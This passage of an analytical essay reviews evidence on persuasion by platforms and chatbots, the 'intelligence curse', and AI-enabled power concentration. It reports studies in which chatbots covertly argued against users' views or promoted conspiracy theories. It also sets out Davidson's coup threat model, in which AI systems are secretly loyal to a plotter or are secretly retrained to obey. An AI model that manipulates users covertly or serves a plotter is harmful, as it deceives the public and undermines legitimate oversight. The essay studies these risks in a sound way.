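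Facebook's best-known experiment had a much smaller effect. For a week in 2012, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock hid some emotional posts from users' feeds in a study of 689,003 people, published as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 they wrote. That may not reflect a change in mood, since people might avoid cheerful posts when their friends seem gloomy. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts that the public outcry was about consent and ethical review. Users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service.

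Around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook's owner, Meta, let outside academics run several experiments with its staff. In one, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order chosen by the algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In another, researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users, and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. In a third, with nearly 63,000 users, researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

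These results are good evidence that adjusting one person's feed for a few weeks won't change that person's politics, but weaker evidence about feeds in general. Critics pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the algorithm tested was not the usual one. An experiment on individuals also can't detect a change that affects everybody at once. When Facebook changed its News Feed in 2018, European political parties responded by publishing more negative material, and giving one user a different feed would not have changed how those parties behaved.

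### Personality ads and Cambridge Analytica

The most direct support for psychological targeting comes from Sandra Matz and colleagues, who published *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* in 2017. They used Facebook "likes" to pick out groups of people who were probably extraverted or introverted, then showed them beauty ads written for one type or the other. Women who saw an ad that matched their type were about 50% more likely to buy. But only 390 of the 3.1 million women reached bought anything, so matching raised purchases from roughly 10 per 100,000 women to 15.

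Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected that the comparison was not properly random. Facebook's software selects which members of an audience see each ad and favors those likely to respond, so it may have shown the matched and mismatched ads to different kinds of women. The result is suggestive, but the true effect could be smaller.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made this kind of targeting famous. About 270,000 people took a personality quiz through a Facebook app that also collected their friends' data, which gave the firm data on up to 87 million people. Its executives boasted of what it could do with psychological profiles, but nobody has published a controlled test of whether its ads changed votes. Britain's data-protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available methods and that some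 of its staff doubted its claims.

The firm's effect on the election is therefore unknown, though other evidence makes a large effect unlikely. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Taking the data was still a serious abuse, and would have been even if the firm had never shown anyone an ad.

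### Chatbots that argue back

Conversation with AI persuades people more than advertising does. The largest study of it, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), drew on about 77,000 responses from people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The average persuasive conversation moved their ratings by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message on the same subject.

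The study also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Factor | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Using the person's views, and sometimes demographic details, or not | 0.4 |
| Model size | Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Information | A prompt to give facts and evidence, or just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Later training | Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o | 3.5 |

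Personal data added little, at most one point with any method of using it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which messages tailored to the recipient were also not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When they gave GPT-4 basic facts about its opponents, such as age, education and party, the people debating it had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human. Without those facts, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than humans. But the 81% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%), and it compares GPT-4 with people, not GPT-4 with and without the data. The larger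 study tested personal data more directly and is the better guide to how much such data adds.

Zuboff could reply that Google knows far more about people than a few demographic facts. A company with years of someone's searches might find arguments that none of these experiments tried. A chatbot also learns about people while talking to them, so a profile supplied beforehand may add little even if tailoring helps persuade them.

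Data about other people helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a program that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies with this program made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made a small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This fits Viljoen's point that data matters largely for what it reveals about others. But the researchers got their data from paid volunteers, so a ban on secret data collection would not have stopped them.

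### Why machines beat debating champions

By 2026, chatbots could out-argue professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

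The models' main advantage seems to be speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

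A persuasive AI model can do harm without knowing anything about the person it is talking to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans, and found that the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The people who train and instruct these models have a lot of influence over what the models will argue for.

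### From opinions to actions, and how long they last

Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort. To test something closer to real politics, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the comparison with canvassers, the chatbot also raised more money for Save the Children, to which each participant could give up to £1. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the chatbot raised 21 pence more.

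In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts changed opinions the most and increased signing the least, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A campaign could therefore gain by getting its existing supporters to act, even if it won no new ones. All these actions required little of the participants, who were being paid for their time.

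The effects of persuasion fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the debating contest, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The fundraising experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months later. It is impressive that a 14-minute conversation had any effect months later, but anyone who wanted to maintain a change in people's opinions would have to keep talking to them.

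### Elections

In an experiment described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had each of them talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved toward that candidate by at most about four points on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that few of the Americans changed how they planned to vote.

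In Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points, and roughly one person in ten named a different choice afterward, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Americans may have known more about Trump and Harris, and held firmer views of them, than Canadians and Poles did about their own candidates. About a third of the effect remained after a month. All the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot they knew would try to persuade them.

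Most people never have such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections and found very few. In one campaign that sent voters AI-written text messages, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that is 170 to 340 people. If the chatbot persuaded one in five of them, the campaign would gain at most 68 votes.

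Tadepalli also argues that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and results for AI-generated ads may not apply to conversations with an AI.

Ordinary chatbots that people already consult don't have this problem of getting attention. One could slip unprompted political arguments into its answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their support for the policy shifted by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

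The hidden campaign probably failed because the subject rarely came up, not because secrecy weakens an argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 issues tested. Secrecy helps a persuader, but it also limits how much the persuader can say, because raising a subject too often would reveal the intent.

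### Why tiny effects can matter

One percentage point is still a lot of people if hundreds of millions use the same chatbot. The 2010 Facebook message shows how a small effect could matter in an election. If a state had three million Facebook users, split evenly between two parties, and the company showed the message only to one party's 1.5 million supporters, a 0.39-point increase in turnout would give that party about 5,900 extra votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

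Facebook would have to guess which party each person supports, and behavioral data is good for this. If it guessed wrong about one recipient in five, the party's net gain would fall to about 3,500 votes, which would still be plenty. Personal data is useful here for deciding whom to contact, even though it adds little to what a chatbot says. This supports a modest form of Zuboff's idea of economies of action.

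But almost anything can decide an election that close, including the weather or the layout of the ballot. A company that could add 3,500 votes would decide only a few races, and it would not know in advance which ones. That is a worrying amount of power for a private company, but it is far less than the power to choose the government.

Competition should shrink the effects further. Most experiments compare people who hear a persuasive case with people who hear nothing on the subject, but in an election the other side responds. Jones and colleagues note that messages urging people to vote usually have less effect in important elections, when many campaigns are sending them. Chatbots may also be cheap enough for both sides to use. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the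 cost of reaching people, and $100 by traditional methods. With $10 million, a campaign using chatbots could persuade between 133,000 and 208,000 voters instead of 100,000, but this advantage would last only until its opponent used them too.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides can use the best chatbots, the companies that make them can decide which positions the chatbots argue for. Laboratory experiments, in which no opposing side responds, may be a poor model of an American election but a better one of a country where a single company or government controls most of what people read.

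### Which literature the evidence favors

The experiments support the safety researchers' view of where persuasive power comes from. Chatbots became more persuasive mainly through training and the amount of information they could give, while data about the listener added less than a point. Banning the secret collection of behavioral data would therefore do very little to make chatbots less persuasive. Zuboff is right that platforms can change what people do on a large scale, but the measured effects are small. Doctorow is also right that critics shouldn't treat the industry's sales claims as evidence of larger effects.

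The experiments give much less support to the idea that persuasion could lead to extreme power. Hadshar already doubted that interfering with public understanding could produce an extreme concentration of power by itself, and later evidence mostly strengthens that doubt. Persuasion works when people agree to listen, and its effect wears off when the conversation stops. Someone who wanted to rule by persuasion would need to control where people get their information, which is closer to Doctorow's worry about monopoly than to a fear of irresistible arguments.

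Kalla's experiment is the nearest test of that danger. It found a one-point shift over eight weeks, which is not enough to make a country accept a takeover. But the experiment covered only one economic policy, and its participants could still read the news and talk to people whose chatbots had not been altered. Nobody has tested what would happen over several years if nearly every source people relied on leaned the same way.

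## Whether powerful actors would still need users, workers and citizens

Persuading people is worthwhile only while their choices matter. Advertisers try to influence shoppers because shoppers have money, and politicians court voters because votes decide elections. Many AI safety researchers fear a future in which those in power could mostly stop trying to persuade people. A data company needs people to monitor and sell to, but the owners of advanced AI might need them for very little.

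In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. For example, Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because good programmers were scarce. Once AI does most work better and more cheaply, Drago and Laine argue, the powerful lose their economic reason to pay people, educate them or keep them healthy. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse". They don't think it is inevitable, and they want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

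Powerful actors now depend on people for data, spending, labor, and cooperation in running governments and armed forces. This gives people leverage only if they can withhold what they supply and are hard to replace.

### Data

An advertising platform needs fresh data all the time, because last year's searches are a poor guide to what someone will buy tonight. A language model needs an enormous amount of human writing, but most of it only once. Google's advertising income would stop if every user left, but if everyone stopped posting online, existing language models would keep working and slowly go out of date. People can't gain bargaining power by withholding writing they have already supplied.

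AI developers have also found partial substitutes. One is synthetic data, which is text that other models write. Microsoft reported that synthetic data made up 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, a small language model it released in December 2024, and that web pages rewritten by models made up another 15%. Another substitute is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek used this method to train its R1-Zero model to reason without giving it human examples of reasoning.

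Synthetic data and automated practice both have limits as substitutes for data from people. The models that write synthetic data were themselves trained on data from people. Automated practice has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but is harder to use where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Companies also still want data from their users. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer chatbot to let it train on their conversations, with the setting on by default. The leading companies don't publish how much of their training data comes from users, so outsiders can't measure how far their dependence on users' data has fallen.

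The human data AI companies most lack may be what skilled workers know but have never written down. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses this tacit knowledge as a barrier to automation. An employer could try to collect it by recording people as they work. This would give the workers something to bargain with, but perhaps only once, since the recordings could help replace them.

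### Spending

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, according to a 2024 figure cited by Kulveit and colleagues. This gives people power over what companies do. They sometimes use it deliberately, for example in a boycott, but more often they use it without thinking, by buying what they want. Companies make coffee if people with money want it.

When a company replaces workers with machines, most of the lost consumer spending falls on other businesses. This weakens a common objection to the intelligence curse, that companies can't afford to impoverish their own customers. Suppose a supermarket chain saves $300 million a year in wages by replacing 10,000 workers. If those workers used to spend 5% of their pay in its shops, the chain loses at most $15 million in sales. Every company has the same incentive, so together they could destroy a market that all of them rely on.

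The objection shows that rapid automation could cause a slump, but not that ordinary people would remain the customers afterward. Drago and Laine answer that an economy needs buyers, but these could be states that want weapons, companies that want chips and electricity, or rich people who want to settle Mars. Government payments could keep ordinary people spending, but only while the government chose to make them.

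Companies' dependence on people as customers has probably weakened least so far. The AI industry offers a small preview of an economy in which companies sell to each other instead of to people, since OpenAI is a big customer of Microsoft, which owns part of it. But both companies need customers outside the industry to recover what they spend, and most of those customers ultimately sell to people.

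### Labor

Workers have leverage over their employers because they can strike, quit or report them to the authorities. Drago and Laine expect companies to escape this leverage by replacing staff with AI from the most junior up, a process they call "pyramid replacement". Companies would first stop hiring beginners because AI can do their tasks, then lay off junior staff, perhaps during a recession, and later managers. Drago and Laine expect regulation, unions, the difficulty of building good robots and jobs that depend on personal relationships to slow this down.

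The process should show up first inside AI companies, which have the best systems and are the most enthusiastic about using them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, calculates that the value of this usage at OpenAI's customer prices was recently doubling about every month. A day of an agent's time is not necessarily a day of useful work, though. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

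The clearest claim that AI now does a large part of a company's research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

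People at these companies still do work that the agents don't. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. METR's tests, reported by Newsroom America, suggest why. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

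Whether these gaps last matters more than their present size. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gave the 27-hour figure for the longest tasks that public models complete half the time, and METR has found that this length doubles about every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the rate of doubling changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The lengths themselves were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single number, but it mostly describes tasks with checkable answers.

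People outside the AI companies use agents much less. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest beyond its original audience of software developers. Adoption outside OpenAI was still lower and uneven. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and they measured how much people use the tool, not how many jobs it replaces.

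Labor's share of income is a broader measure. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of American gross domestic income, which is low compared with recent decades. This figure isn't comparable with the one of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use, which also counts part of what self-employed people earn. The share has drifted down since about 1970, so AI can't explain most of the fall. The fall fits the safety researchers' prediction but is so far only weak evidence for it.

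The prediction is also consistent with good wages today. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse shortly before it is complete. When AI can do only nine-tenths of a job, the person who does the last tenth is more valuable than before. A senior researcher at OpenAI may therefore have more leverage in 2026 than in 2023, even if the company's agents are getting closer to replacing that researcher.

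### Would people still have jobs, or own the machines?

Many economists doubt that human work would become worthless even if AI did everything better. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), Noah Smith relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in what they are relatively best at. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because she can't bill clients for the hours she spends typing. The supply of AI chips is also limited, so the owners of AI may use it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people.

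This argument shows that people could find work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Suppose renting a computer to run AI costs $50 an hour, and the AI does as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person does in five. Employers will then pay a human bookkeeper at most $10 an hour. If new chip factories bring the rent down to $5, that maximum falls to $1. Smith's optimism depends on chips staying scarce compared with the valuable things AI could do. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who points out that people need food and AI does not, so competition could push wages below what a person needs to survive. Someone earning $1 an hour would also gain little leverage by threatening to quit.

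Ownership is a better answer to the problem of income. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade considered a highly automated economy and proposed spreading property much more widely so that ordinary people would share in the profits. Norway has done something similar with oil. Its national fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

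People have less leverage from owning a machine than from doing the work it does. If a million workers stay at home, production stops, but it continues while small shareholders sell their shares or vote out a board. Shareholders also need courts to enforce their rights, so they are secure only if the government is willing to protect people it may no longer need.

### When workers no longer pay for the government

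One reason for a government to care about workers is that it taxes them. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then reduces wages to 10 and raises profits to 90.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 18 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 21 |
| Share from wages | 69% | 14% |

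Before the change, a school program that raised all wages by a tenth would have brought in 1.8 in extra tax. Afterward it would bring in only 0.3, making it a much worse investment for the government. Revenue also falls by about a fifth, just when more people may need help. Revenue would recover if the government raised its tax on profits to about 26% or the economy grew by 24%, but neither would restore the government's financial interest in people's wages.

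In reality, people also pay sales taxes, and many own shares in the companies whose profits the government taxes. The example also starts with an unusually high share of revenue from profits. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' revenues become more like those of Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% of its revenue from oil.

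Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they depended on them for taxes and military service. They add that South Korea and Taiwan, both once dictatorships, educated their people to grow their economies and became democracies about two generations later. If a government no longer needed its people's money or skills, this pressure toward democracy would weaken.

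### What oil has done to governments

Drago and Laine model the intelligence curse on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer people and worse governments than one would expect. A ruler with oil money doesn't need to develop a population that can pay taxes. But political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences, and that the pattern was not confined to the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money could tax people lightly and buy their support, they could spend more on police and soldiers, and oil wealth did less than other kinds of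 growth to move people into education and skilled jobs.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparisons between oil-rich and oil-poor countries can miss many other differences between them. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, to test whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. They found that this generally did not happen, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

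Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long time span hid a change. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments took over the industry in the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found that oil did hold back democracy after that. If they are right, who receives the money matters a great deal. AI profits now go to private companies, so a government might never collect enough of them to become independent of its people, and the companies would gain that independence instead.

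Rulers with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned just over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. The same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt, which gave Oman's sultan a reason to provide for his people even though he did not need their taxes.

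Norway did well because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the political damage from oil. This is encouraging for rich democracies, and it weakens the claim that lost tax revenue alone would ruin them. Drago and Laine answer that AI would be a stronger curse than oil because it doesn't run out and could replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil state needs. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI would let rulers govern and use force without people's cooperation.

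### The many hands of tyranny

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and borrows the rest from his subjects. He needs people to collect the taxes, guard the prisons and fire on the crowd, and if enough of them refuse, he is helpless. The ability to refuse this work gives subjects stronger leverage than paying taxes does, because it works even in a dictatorship with enough oil not to need their taxes.

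Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, gives the example of a coup in Ghana on episode 46 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast. The soldiers who seized power eventually handed it back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed. Davidson argues that powerful enough AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a regime lacks. For now, people still staff every country's army, police and civil service, although governments are automating parts of their work. Davidson adds that under current American law it might be legal to program military robots simply to obey the president.

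Anthropic uses the same argument in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. As a remedy, Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help, as the people it replaces might have done, even if Anthropic itself is asking. An absolute rule forbids Claude from assisting the most extreme attempts to seize illegitimate control of a society. In less obvious cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

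*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, compares Claude's refusals with conscientious objection, which people normally grant only to those with real moral commitments. For preventing a power grab, whether Claude has a conscience matters less than whether it refuses reliably. Human soldiers make a coup difficult partly because they have different families, friends and beliefs, so a plotter has to win over many of them separately. A million copies of one AI model have the same training, so they might all refuse, but anyone who secretly retrained the model could make them all obey.

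The company that trains the model is in the best position to do this. Lawfare objects that a constitution should limit a ruler's power to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document does not aim to do so. Anthropic wrote the document and can rewrite it. It applies only to the company's general-access models, so a specialized model could have different rules. The promise that models will refuse Anthropic's own requests is useful only if outsiders can confirm that the company has trained them to do so.

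Refusing to help might also not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over what soldiers expect one another to do. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers who would have resisted assume that everyone else has given in, so a minority can defeat a majority. Davidson says a coup could succeed if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing.

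Anthropic's absolute rules restrict what Claude itself does and do not require it to stop others. This is sensible, because an AI system that fought anyone it judged to be a usurper could cause a disaster if it judged wrongly. Anthropic also admits that Claude often sees only part of a situation and can't consult trusted colleagues, as a clerk who receives a strange order can. A plotter could divide the work among many AI systems so that each part looked harmless.

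### Protected without being useful

People's safety depends on more than their usefulness. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and children, who produce little. Enslaved people in the American South produced enormous wealth, but the law gave them hardly any protection.

Slavery fits the argument if the argument is about people's leverage rather than their usefulness. Slaveholders depended on enslaved people's labor but used violence to stop them from withholding it. This dependence gave slaveholders a reason to keep enslaved people alive and under control, not to free them. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it gave £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Enslaved people in Haiti had won their freedom decades earlier by fighting for it.

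Pensioners have more leverage than their output suggests, because they vote and many own property. Workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. Most children will grow up to work, but governments also pay for the care of children who will never be able to hold a job. Affection and moral belief explain that spending better than any economic return does. Drago and Laine accept that moral change and growing wealth helped make states kinder, and that AI could make generosity much cheaper. They worry that kindness may not last when it brings no advantage and rival states save money by doing without it.

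These examples also come from societies where a working majority supports a dependent minority, and nobody has seen one where nearly everyone depends on a few. The small Gulf monarchies come closest. Foreigners make up more than 90% of Qatar's workforce but have far fewer rights than its citizens, many of whom have comfortable government jobs and generous benefits. So the citizens live well, even though the economy could spare them more easily than the foreigners who do most of the work. But they have little say in how their country is run, like the comfortable, powerless people in Kulveit and colleagues' account of relative disempowerment. Their rulers also need their loyalty, and Drago and Laine, following Eibl and Hertog, think the threat of revolt helps to explain why most Gulf monarchies built welfare states. A ruler with an automated army would have much less to fear from a revolt,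 and there is no example yet of how such a ruler would treat people.

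## Business model or capability as the source of the danger

A company that no longer needed people's labor might still treat them well if it earned its money by serving them. Zuboff's theory encourages this hope, because she attributes the harm technology companies do to their business model. Safety researchers mostly attribute the danger to what AI can do, so a change of business model would not reassure them much.

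### The two claims

In *'The goal is to automate us'* (Naughton, 2019), an interview published when her book came out, Zuboff said that "it is easy to imagine the digital without surveillance capitalism", and that the technology is only the puppet. Applied to AI, her claim would be that the same system becomes safe, or at least much safer, if its owner earns money in another way. This extends what she said, because she was talking about harms such as manipulation and lost privacy, almost four years before ChatGPT.

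Zuboff's criticism would still apply to a company that merely dropped ads. She told Naughton that surveillance capitalism is no more limited to advertising than mass production was to the Model T, and that it had already spread to insurance, retail and healthcare. Her criticism covers any company that profits from predictions about people using data it took from them, but not one that charges a bank for writing software.

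The capability claim is that sufficiently strong AI endangers people regardless of who owns it or how they earn money. The danger from misaligned AI depends on how much a system can do, because a system that can break into a power grid is dangerous in any company once it stops obeying. The danger of a coup depends on how much stronger one group's AI is than everyone else's. Forethought lists three conditions that would make a coup more likely, and none of them concerns a company's income.

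### How AI companies earn their money

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), ads would appear in the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not in more expensive plans. The company promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would not try to maximize the time people spend on ChatGPT. In its first tests, it kept ads away from conversations about health and politics.

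OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by August the system chose ads based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, their wider use of ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers paid by the click or had the system optimize for a result such as a sale. This is very close to what Zuboff calls a behavioral futures market. The promise not to sell data doesn't change that, because Google and Facebook also earn most of their money by keeping the data and selling the chance to reach people.

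Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. The company aims for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. OpenAI's finance chief said in early December that ads had been earning money at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The company expected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

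Those are annual rates, so the total for the year must be much lower. Suppose ads had earned at a rate of $1 billion a year from launch to the end of August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December. Even on these generous assumptions, the total would be only about $1.3 billion, or 4% of OpenAI's revenue. The rest comes mainly from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay for what they use.

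Meta, by contrast, gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising. In October 2025 it announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see. It gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose ads. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

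Anthropic sells no ads. *Claude is a space to think*, which the company published in February 2026, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic did not rule out ads in the future, and promised only to be open about its reasons if it changed its mind. It also competes with OpenAI and had mocked chatbot ads in its Super Bowl commercials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called those commercials "dishonest", according to AIChief, and replied that ads pay for free access while Anthropic sells an expensive product to "rich people".

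In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

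### Four cases

If the business model is the source of the danger, removing ads should make AI safe, even AI that can carry out long tasks by itself. If capability is the source, such AI should be more dangerous than weaker AI, with or without ads.

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by ads | Facebook's News Feed in 2018, which gave angry posts a bigger audience | The free version of ChatGPT in late 2026, which has a reason to steer purchases |
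| Not funded by ads | A paid translation service that deletes each text afterward | Claude in late 2026, which has no advertisers to please but can break into computers |

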